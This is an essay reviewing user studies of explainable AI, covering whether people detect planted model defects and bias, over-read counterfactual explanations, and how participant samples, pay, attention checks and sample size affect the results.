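In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists and machine learning practitioners at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the researchers had added problems to it after interviewing other data scientists. Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can inspect each one on a chart.

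| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| 20 misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

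The first four problems were defects planted in the data, and participants found them 11 times out of a possible 44, or 25%. Including the last two problems raises the overall detection rate considerably, but those were easier to find because the questions pointed to them. For example, one question asked whether the model would work well on current data.

Even 25% may be too high, since Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests. No participants explored clean data, so we don't know how often people would have voiced such doubts without any defects to find. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

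Many participants relied on the charts' appearance or the tools' popularity. One saw the defect in the chart, a spike in predicted income at age 38, but treated the explanation as a reason to believe the pattern: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not rate it significantly less ready to deploy. Only 18% of all participants rated its readiness low. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on charts of individual predictions, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two types of chart.

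### Models biased by sex and race

Two recent studies tested whether people notice when a model discriminates. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 818 people, mostly non-experts, about a model that recommended loans to men more often than to women. Each person saw seven scenarios with explanations. One scenario compared a man and a woman who matched on every input except gender but received different recommendations.

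After each scenario, participants answered comprehension questions, such as which input mattered most, and separate questions about bias. Displays that people understood better also made them perceive more bias and trust the model less. In one experiment, explicitly showing each input's effect helped people detect bias slightly better (d = 0.22). Trust rose when the researchers made the model fairer (d = 0.44). It also rose a little when they redesigned a biased model's display to make the bias less noticeable, although comprehension barely changed (d = 0.19). People can read a chart correctly and still miss what it implies about fairness.

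However, the bias questions measure detection only loosely. One asked whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", and anyone who saw sex listed as an input could say yes. Another asked whether the model used all the inputs it should, so a person who objected only that a loan model ought to consider credit history would have scored higher for perceiving bias.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used a much cruder defect. Its model predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everyone would pass (94.8%).

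The 83 participants reviewed eight candidates with the model's predictions and decided whether each would pass an exam. One group saw little more than this. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures, profiles of similar candidates, and charts of the candidate's scores. All this information was accurate, but none of it showed that the model used only race and sex. The profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results. Giving the model's predictions for them instead would have made the pattern easier to see.

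In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other groups, and nobody in any group fully described the rule. People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the rest. The study had no fair model for comparison, so some of the 12 may have raised a general worry about race and gender without noticing a pattern.

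### A questionnaire that did not predict detection

In a September 2026 study of job recommendations, Verheyden and colleagues measured both understanding and detection. They invented 10,000 candidates and planted biases by age, gender and language fluency in a system that suggests vacancies. Participants used a dashboard with four fairness measures and an overall score that combined them.

The questionnaire combined factual questions, predictions of how the dashboard would behave and explanations in the participant's own words. Six of its nine questions required written answers, and the multiple-choice questions had at least four options as well as "I don't know". Participants answered it before and after using the dashboard.

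For the detection task, each person chose an attribute and named the group that suffered the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 (60%) were right. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong.

Neither questionnaire score predicted who would succeed, and neither did perceived understanding or mental effort. Successful participants spent longer on the task (p = .011) and were younger (p = .020). Verheyden and colleagues think understanding mattered little because the dashboard shows at a glance which groups have the worst scores. People could find the answer without knowing how the scores worked, and someone who chose gender could also have guessed it from general knowledge.

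The result doesn't rule out a connection between understanding and detection. With 42 people in one group and 28 in the other, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 16 percentage points in questionnaire scores. Understanding may also matter more when no dashboard ranks the groups. Participants were told that a bias existed, so the study couldn't show whether they would have suspected one without being told, or whether they would have reported bias in a fair system.

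### Why people miss a defect

A person who approves a defective model may have received an explanation that didn't show the defect, misread one that did, or seen the defect and decided that it didn't matter. A single rating of whether the model is ready to use can't distinguish these causes. Baer and colleagues make a related criticism of studies that gave people incorrect explanations. Most of those studies measured the accuracy of people's AI-assisted decisions, so any harm could have come from a change in people's trust rather than in their understanding.

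Each cause needs its own control condition:

| Cause of the miss | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation did not show the defect | The attribution omits Hugo's postcode | Tell some people about the defect, then see whether they can tell the faulty model's explanations from a sound model's |
| The person misread it | She thinks −0.4 means that postcode hardly mattered | Add a plain sentence: "Hugo's postcode lowered his score" |
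| The person did not think it mattered | He assumes the bank has a good reason to use postcodes | State the defect outright and ask whether the bank should use the software |

Researchers also need a group that sees the faulty model without an explanation, and a group that sees a sound model with the same kind of explanation. Both models should give the same outputs for the cases shown, so people can't identify the faulty one from its answers. If someone rejects the sound model, that is a false alarm, and researchers can score it like an objection to a correct step in a text.

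Suppose 35% of people reject the postcode model after seeing the attribution, compared with 20% who see no explanation. If 30% also reject a sound model with an attribution, much of the apparent benefit is probably general suspicion. If only 10% do, the attribution is helping people identify the fault. If adding a plain sentence to the attribution raises the rejection rate for the faulty model to 70%, many of the people who missed the fault probably misread the attribution, and a clearer display could prevent that. If 25% still approve the model when told outright that it marks down certain postcodes, a better chart won't change their minds, because they disagree about whether the bank should use postcodes at all.

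## Loan decisions and reading more into an explanation than it says

Someone who misreads a number in an explanation will probably get a question about that number wrong. But a person can read everything correctly and then draw conclusions that don't follow from it. Questions about the explanation's contents won't reveal this over-reading, because the person can answer all of them.

People can easily read more into a counterfactual explanation than it says. This kind of explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank that refused Ana's loan application might write to her, "With 5,000 more income, you would have been approved." Such letters could become common in Europe. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their personal data would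 have changed the result.

### What Ana's letter leaves open

The letter is accurate. Ana earns 40,000 and repays 15,000 a year, and the toy loan rule requires an income of three times her repayments, or 45,000. But Ana has only the letter, not the rule. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses a nearly identical sentence and describes several ways acting on it could go wrong. The table combines the paper's points with some that follow from the toy rule.

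| Ana's conclusion | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|
| Anyone who earns 45,000 gets a loan | The amount depends on repayments. Ben earns 50,000, and the system refused him |
| Only a higher income would help | She would also qualify if she cut her repayments to 13,333 |
| Income counted most against her | Banks may choose to mention whatever is easiest to change. Something she can't change may have counted more |
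| A better-paid job will get her the loan | If the system also considers length of employment, changing jobs could count against her |
| The more a factor improves, the better | A model might prefer people with two to four years in their job to people with five or more |
| She can earn 45,000 next year and reapply | The bank may have retrained the model by then |
| She will get a good interest rate | A low rate may require different changes |

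Some of these conclusions may be true at a particular bank. Ana's mistake is to think she learned them from the letter.

Readers can also mistake an explanation of an AI system's prediction for an explanation of what causes the outcome in the real world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, told people about Tom, whose salary an AI system had predicted to be below £30,000. One group also read counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants rated how strongly they would recommend each of nine such changes to Tom to raise his salary.

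People who read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than people who knew only the prediction (p < .001). The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the factors predicted salary (p = .36), so the counterfactuals seem to have changed beliefs about causes in particular. In a second experiment, a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, not causes, lowered recommendations to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. However, the note came close to telling participants how to answer.

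### Separating stated from unstated information

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested over-reading in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* by asking readers about stated and unstated information. Stated information is anything a reader can work out from the explanation alone. Unstated information is relevant to the explanation, but a reader can't work it out from the explanation alone.

The participants were 200 crowdworkers in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They read about models that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a patient had a high risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four types of explanation:

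- a feature importance chart, with bars for how much the model relied on each measurement overall;
- a decision surface, which is a map of how one patient's prediction would change as two measurements varied;
- a counterfactual, which gave the smallest change to two measurements that would alter one patient's prediction;
- the model itself, as a decision tree for half the participants and an equation for the rest.

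Each explanation concerned a different disease and patient, so people couldn't combine what they learned. For each explanation, they judged one statement about information it gave and one about information it left out, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". With a feature importance chart, for example, the first statement was that the model used all seven measurements and relied most on glucose. The second was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The right answer to the second was "cannot infer", because the bars showed how much each measurement mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

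| Explanation | Stated items correct | Unstated items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression coefficients. Guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance on most unstated items. They chose "cannot infer" for about 28% of the unstated items, where it was correct, and about 19% of the stated ones, where it was wrong. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of only about 0.3.

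Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their evidence is thin. People recognised the limits of counterfactuals significantly more often than those of the other three types. However, of the four types, they understood the model itself least and still over-read it about as much as the decision surface. The counterfactual result may also reflect confusion. People scored 53% on the stated items for counterfactuals, close to what they would get by choosing "true" or "false" at random, and a confused reader who picks "cannot infer" gets the unstated item right.

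Some of the items are also debatable. A participant who answered that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk of diabetes may have been using medical knowledge without thinking the chart showed this. One item about the decision tree asked whether blood pressure had the most impact on a patient's prediction, and the answer counted as correct was "cannot infer". But the whole tree was on the screen, so the right answer depends on what "most impact" means.

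### Confidence in each answer

Participants also rated their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. For all four types of explanation, people who answered stated items correctly were more confident than people who didn't. But on unstated items, people who over-read the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. This difference was significant for feature importance (p < .001) and the model itself (p = .03), but not for the other two types.

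Xuan and colleagues describe people as well calibrated on stated information and overconfident when they misread, and the averages fit. On stated items, mean confidence was 72 and 64% of answers were correct. On unstated items, mean confidence was 67, but only about 28% of answers were correct.

The reversal has another possible cause. People may choose "cannot infer" because they are unsure, so low confidence would go with the right answer even if they had not noticed any limit to the explanation. The researchers checked whether less confident participants chose this option more often, and found little difference. But that check compares people with one another, so it doesn't show whether each person chose the option on the items that confused them most. A separate "I don't know" option would have helped distinguish being unsure from noticing a limit.

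### Can a chatbot correct over-reading?

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. An applicant called Alex had scored 31 and needed 50. All nine understood that Alex would have to make all the changes in his counterfactual explanation together. But seven also assumed that the factors in the explanation had mattered most to his score. One reasoned that if a factor had to increase, it must have counted against him.

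The interviewees also saw individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one applicant's score would change if one factor varied and the others stayed the same. All nine applied Alex's curves to another applicant, much as people in Chromik and colleagues' study drew general rules from a few applicants' SHAP scores. When asked how Alex could reach a score of 50, they added up the gains from separate curves. The researchers counted this question as answerable from the curves, but adding the gains is reliable only if no factor changes another's effect on the score.

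Showing all the explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. A chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct them either, because people still didn't know what was wrong with their reading of the original explanation. The researchers therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that first tells users why their question can't be answered from the explanation on the screen, then shows them a suitable one.

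They tested it online with 316 people in six groups. Three groups saw local feature importance (SHAP scores for one applicant), and three saw ICE curves. For each type, one group had only the explanation and a short description of it. Another could also question a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but offered no alternative, and the third used the full Navigator.

After studying two sample applicants, everyone answered five questions about each of two new ones, without the chatbot. Four of the five were about that applicant, such as which factors had affected the score most and what would happen if one factor increased. The fifth was about the whole model, such as whether a factor was the most important one for all applicants. Every question offered the answer "cannot tell from this explanation", which was correct for six of the ten. The scores on those six were:

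| Condition | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All the differences between conditions were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues combined the whole-model questions with the other unanswerable ones, so these scores don't show whether people over-read more about other applicants or about the one they were looking at.

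General caution can't explain the improvement, because scores also rose with the Navigator on the four answerable questions, where people who had merely become more cautious should have done worse. The paper's figures for these questions conflict, but both sets show a rise. For feature importance, the paper reports 67.6% with the explanation only and 80.4% with the Navigator, while the overall scores imply about 80% and 91%.

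It is less clear that conversation caused the improvement. Only the chatbot groups were told to find out what they could and could not learn from the explanation. Their suggested questions included whether it showed which factors mattered most for this applicant or for everyone, which closely matched two of the test questions. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study. A group that read a page about the explanation's limits for the same time would show whether the chatbot was necessary. The online study did not test counterfactual explanations or ask people how confident they were in each answer.

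### Including questions the explanation cannot answer

A comprehension test should include some items whose right answer is "cannot tell from this explanation", and researchers should score those items separately. In the Navigator study, someone who gave that answer to every item would have scored 60% overall. The people who saw ICE curves and used the chatbot that explained limits averaged 49%, though they had clearly learned something.

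Suppose Ana's letter reads: "With 5,000 more income and no other change, you would have been approved. A smaller rise would not have been enough." Two people, Ines and Jonas, know that Ana earns 40,000. They read the letter and answer four questions, with their confidence in brackets:

| Question | Right answer | Ines | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Ana earned 45,000 and nothing else were different, what would the system decide? | Approved | Approved (95) | Cannot tell (40) |
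| What if she earned 43,000? | Refused | Refused (90) | Cannot tell (35) |
| Kim earns 45,000. What does the system decide about Kim? | Cannot tell | Approved (90) | Cannot tell (45) |
| Which factor counted most against Ana? | Cannot tell | Income (85) | Cannot tell (40) |
| **Stated items** | | **2 of 2** | **0 of 2** |
| **Unstated items** | | **0 of 2** | **2 of 2** |
| **Total** | | **2 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

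Ines understood the letter but treats it as a rule for everyone, and she is nearly as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones. She might confidently tell Kim to apply. Jonas doesn't read too much into the letter, but he gives the same answer to everything, so he hasn't shown that he understood it or its limits. A clearer letter might help him, but Ines needs to know where the letter stops applying. A real test would need more items, since a person guessing among three options has a one in nine chance of getting both items of one kind right.

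Pairing the items, as with Ana and Kim at the same income, keeps people from spotting the unanswerable ones by their topic. Testers should also ask for a best guess after each "cannot tell", and ask people who give a definite answer whether it came from the explanation or from what they already knew. Someone who expects a high income to help Kim because banks usually favour high earners has not misread Ana's letter.

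## Who takes the tests and what they are paid for

A comprehension score depends on who takes the test and how hard they try. The bank has just refused Ana a loan, so she has good reason to read its letter carefully, whereas participants in the Explanation Navigator study read about a stranger's application. According to Xuan and colleagues, 81% of the participants had less than moderate familiarity with applying for a credit limit, and 71% had less than moderate familiarity with AI systems.

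### How many studies test people at all

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 explainable AI papers for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers checked those 253 and found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

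The true share must be higher. The search paired "user" and "human" with words like "test", "trial" and "feedback", but not with "study", so it would miss a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". The abstract of Baer and colleagues' experiment, for example, contains none of the required phrases. Pičulin and colleagues reviewed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as this search found. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which evaluated their methods with users.

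Of the 128 papers, 13 don't report how many people took part. Many also leave out the participants' expertise and their relationship to the authors, who may have asked colleagues for help.

### What each kind of participant can show

The studies in earlier sections drew on very different groups. Mechanical Turk and Prolific are websites where people do short tasks for money.

| Study | Participants | Recruitment and pay |
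|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, apartment prices | 3,800 people in the US | Mechanical Turk; a flat $2.50 in the first two experiments, then $1.50 and $1.00 |
| Hase and Bansal, film reviews and incomes | 32 undergraduates | In person; $15 an hour |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | 28 people | Volunteers |
| Xuan and colleagues, over-reading | 200 people in the UK | Prolific; a flat £2.75 for about 15 minutes |
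| Shymanski and colleagues, pensions | 189 people in the US | Prolific; a bonus for accuracy |
| Ai and colleagues, circuit faults | 150 people | Online |
| Zhou and colleagues, planted maths errors | 129 undergraduates | Volunteers, recruited in class |
| Schut and colleagues, chess | 4 grandmasters | Worked at home, for hours per phase |

Crowd workers are reasonable stand-ins for the general public. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose laypeople because many of the people who use models, or live with their decisions, have no training. A rule that crowd workers can't follow probably doesn't belong in a letter to loan applicants. But crowd workers get only a few minutes of practice, so their results don't show what a loan officer would understand after a year with the same software.

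Hase and Bansal required participants to have taken a course in computer science or statistics because their explanations relied on ideas such as conditional probability. If an explanation doesn't help students with that background, it probably won't help the public, but if it does help them, the public still might not understand it. Zhou and colleagues' students had all taken a maths course beyond high school, and they were checking problems written for schoolchildren. Pupils who can't solve those problems need the explanations more and are less likely to notice when they are wrong.

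Volunteers are often unusually interested in the subject, and some know the researchers. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), which studied an augmented-reality tool for inspecting how an AI system recognises objects, recruited six people with AI experience by email and word of mouth and paid them in candy. This is a sensible way to find out what confuses people about a new interface. It would be a poor way to measure satisfaction, because acquaintances may give kind ratings, though their goodwill is less of a problem when questions have right answers.

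Experts are the right participants for a system that experts will use, but they are hard to recruit. Suh and colleagues found several papers that had tested only two or three. The AlphaZero study needed top players, but results from four of them can't show how chess players in general would do.

Few experiments give experts and laypeople the same task. Baer and colleagues describe one by Morrison and colleagues, in which people identified birds with help from an AI. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. If the researchers had tested only bird experts, they might have concluded that such explanations do little harm. But the experiment measured how well people identified birds, so it can't show whether the experts understood the AI better than the non-experts did.

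Nationality matters too, because someone who has never lived with credit scores may read Ana's letter with different assumptions about how banks decide. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Uwe Peters and Mary Carman reviewed more than 200 user studies and found that most had sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. Three of the studies in the table accepted only residents of the US or the UK.

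### What the money rewards

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews how 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions paid crowd workers. Of these, 83 mention a base payment and 52 mention a bonus, most often for accuracy. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts, and only 12 papers discuss how pay might have affected the results.

Participants on flat pay earn the same amount however carefully they read, and someone who rushes through a 15-minute study in eight minutes earns nearly twice the intended hourly rate. Low scores in these studies may therefore mean that people didn't try.

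Accuracy bonuses give people a reason to try, but how well they work depends on how the bonus is calculated. One study in the review paid $1 for taking part and another $5 to anyone who got more than 65% right. Under that scheme, a person who is sure of passing or sure of failing has no reason to work harder. Another study added five cents for each correct prediction and took away two cents for each wrong one. On a yes/no question, a coin flip earns an average of 1.5 cents, so this penalty wouldn't discourage guessing even if people could skip questions.

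When people state a probability instead of choosing an answer, researchers can base the bonus on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Suppose someone believes there is a 70% chance that the system will approve Kim. If she states a probability r, she expects a penalty of

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²

This is smallest at r = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, it rises to 0.3. A bonus that shrinks in proportion to the score therefore rewards honest confidence ratings. Such a bonus would have been useful in the studies of over-reading, where nothing depended on how people rated their confidence.

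A bonus can also reward people for copying the AI. If researchers pay for correct decisions and the AI is usually right, people can earn most of the bonus without reading the explanations. In the food-plate experiments, every group would have been more accurate if it had copied the AI. Paying people to predict the AI's output before they see it gives them a better reason to read. To reward noticing mistakes, researchers need a test in which the AI is wrong often enough that copying it substantially reduces the bonus.

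Some studies offer a bonus for good work and then pay it to everyone. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) offered 50 cents for high-quality responses and paid it to all 70 participants. Kaur and colleagues mention another study that promised $2 to at least the top half of participants and gave it to everyone. The promise may still have motivated people, but workers who take many studies may come to expect the bonus whatever they do.

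None of these sums is comparable to what is at stake in a loan or a diagnosis. A refused applicant may study an explanation far more closely than a crowd worker would, while a loan officer with 60 files to review may barely glance at it. A laboratory score could therefore underestimate how well the applicant understands the explanation and overestimate how well the officer does.

The few experiments that varied pay had mixed results. Kaur and colleagues cite one in which rewards affected how much people over-relied on an AI, and another in which the amount at stake made no difference to laypeople's trust, at least over the small range tested. Neither result is about comprehension. A study of comprehension could offer a random half of its participants a bonus. If an explanation helped only the people offered the bonus, the designer would know that readers can understand it but need a reason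 to make the effort.

### Attention checks and exclusions

Researchers use attention checks to find participants who aren't reading. In the study of over-reading, one check asked which information a patient had given the model, and the options were insulin, air pollution, smoking and vitamin supplements. The answer was on the same page. Xuan and colleagues paid everyone but discarded the responses of anyone who failed at least two of the three checks.

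In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), an experiment on finding faults in chocolate bars, the researchers replaced one participant who fell asleep and another who judged the AI instead of the chocolate. The first exclusion is uncontroversial, but the second is harder to justify if the aim is to measure understanding, because misreading the task may be a sign that the display is confusing.

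To see how much this can matter, suppose 100 people read explanation A and 100 read explanation B. A confuses 30 of its readers and B confuses 10. Confused readers score 50%, and everyone else scores 80%.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, everyone included | 71% | 77% |
| Average, confused readers excluded | 80% | 80% |

Excluding the confused readers hides B's whole advantage. Hase and Bansal excluded two people who did badly on a test of the explanation method and the procedure. Most combinations of explanation and dataset had only three to five tests, so losing even one person could noticeably change an estimate.

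Researchers can avoid this problem by giving checks before anyone sees an explanation and by setting the exclusion rules in advance. Zhou and colleagues set their rules after plotting how long people had taken. They removed students who averaged less than 20 seconds or more than 400 seconds per question, but there were only four, too few to affect the results much. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) excluded far more people, analysing data from 698 of its 839 participants. When a study excludes that many, the paper should report the results with and without them.

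### Answers written by chatbots

Participants can pass attention checks by pasting the questions into a chatbot. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Some respondents may be bots. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated agent that answers online surveys, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

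Researchers often rely on workers' approval ratings to ensure quality. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues required a rating above 97% and cited several studies in which highly rated workers were as attentive and honest as people from university pools and commercial panels. Those studies predate ChatGPT. A rating records whether earlier researchers accepted someone's work, so a worker who submits good chatbot answers can keep a very high rating.

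Chatbot answers can hide a real effect on a comprehension test. Suppose an explanation raises people's scores from 65% to 70%, but 30% of the answers in each group come from a chatbot that always scores 95%. The averages become 74% and 77.5%, so the apparent benefit shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. Chatbot answers could also make an explanation look more useful than it is, because in some of the prediction tests, explanations raised LLM simulators' scores much more than people's.

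Accuracy bonuses add to the temptation to use a chatbot, because its answers may earn more than the participant's own. Supervised sessions like Hase and Bansal's are the most reliable way to prevent this, though they cost more and usually require recruiting students. In online studies, researchers can record pasted text and typing patterns. They can also ask participants at the end whether they had help, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. An automated agent could defeat all of these online checks, so it makes sense to repeat at least part of an online study in person when the conclusions are high-stakes.

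### How many people a test needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose people get 65% of answers right with one explanation (p₁) and 70% with another (p₂). For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

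= 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.21) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

Answers from the same person aren't independent, since someone who has misunderstood a rule will get many questions wrong. Researchers therefore multiply the required number of answers by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If each person answers 20 questions and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs about 3,980 answers, or 200 people, compared with 69 people if the answers were independent.

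Longer tests do little to reduce the number of participants needed. With 40 questions instead of 20, each group still needs about 170 people, and adding more questions would never bring that below about 137.

The correlation may also be well above 0.1. Baer and colleagues found that less accurate heatmaps reduced the number of people who predicted well, instead of lowering everyone's score a little. If half of a group works out the AI's rule and scores 90%, while the other half guesses and scores 50%, the correlation is about 0.19 and the study needs nearly 320 people per group. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), a prediction test with 244 participants, also reports large differences between individuals.

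The same formula gives the smallest difference that a study of a given size could detect with 80% power. The figures below assume a correlation of 0.1 and a score of 65% in the weaker group. Guesses in the apartment study were in dollars, so its row shows what a study of the same size could detect if answers were marked right or wrong. The table also includes two other studies of AI explanations, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) and *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024).

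| Study | People per group | Answers each | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices, first experiment | 250 | 10 | 5 points |
| Baer and colleagues, curves | 50 | 20 | 10 points |
| *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* | 40 | 20 | 11 points |
| Explanation Navigator, unanswerable questions | 52 | 6 | 12 points |
| Zhou and colleagues, maths errors | 31 | 10 | 14 points |
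| *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* | 15 | 8 | 20 points |

Small samples are enough to detect large effects. The full Navigator raised scores on unanswerable questions by 37 to 44 points, a difference that is easy to detect with 52 people per group. Most explanations in the prediction tests changed scores by far less.

The formula doesn't fit studies that tested the same people with and without explanations, because comparing people with themselves removes some of the variation. For these studies, power can be estimated roughly from published confidence intervals. Hase and Bansal's intervals imply that their study had 80% power only for true changes of at least about 11 to 19 points, depending on the explanation and test. For the study of four grandmasters, the minimum is about 26 points, even if every puzzle is treated as independent.

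Low power also distorts significant results. With 50 people per group and 20 answers each, a difference has to be about seven points to be significant. If the true difference is five points, the study has less than a one in three chance of detecting it, and any significant result in the right direction will exaggerate the difference.

Researchers should decide in advance what size of difference matters. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a pilot study to choose a sample that could detect a $50,000 difference in how far people deviated from the model's prices. Xuan and colleagues assumed in their 2024 study that 20 people for each of eight combinations of model and explanation would give high power, and recruited 200 to be safe. A fixed number per combination can't guarantee high power, because the sample needed depends on the size of the effect. Peters and Carman had already criticised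 the field for this in *Unjustified sample sizes and generalizations in Explainable AI research* (2023).

Simple online tests make larger samples affordable. Paying two groups of 200 people £2.75 each would cost £1,100 before the platform's fees. An hour of supervised testing would cost $6,000 for the same number of people at $15 each, not counting the researchers' time.
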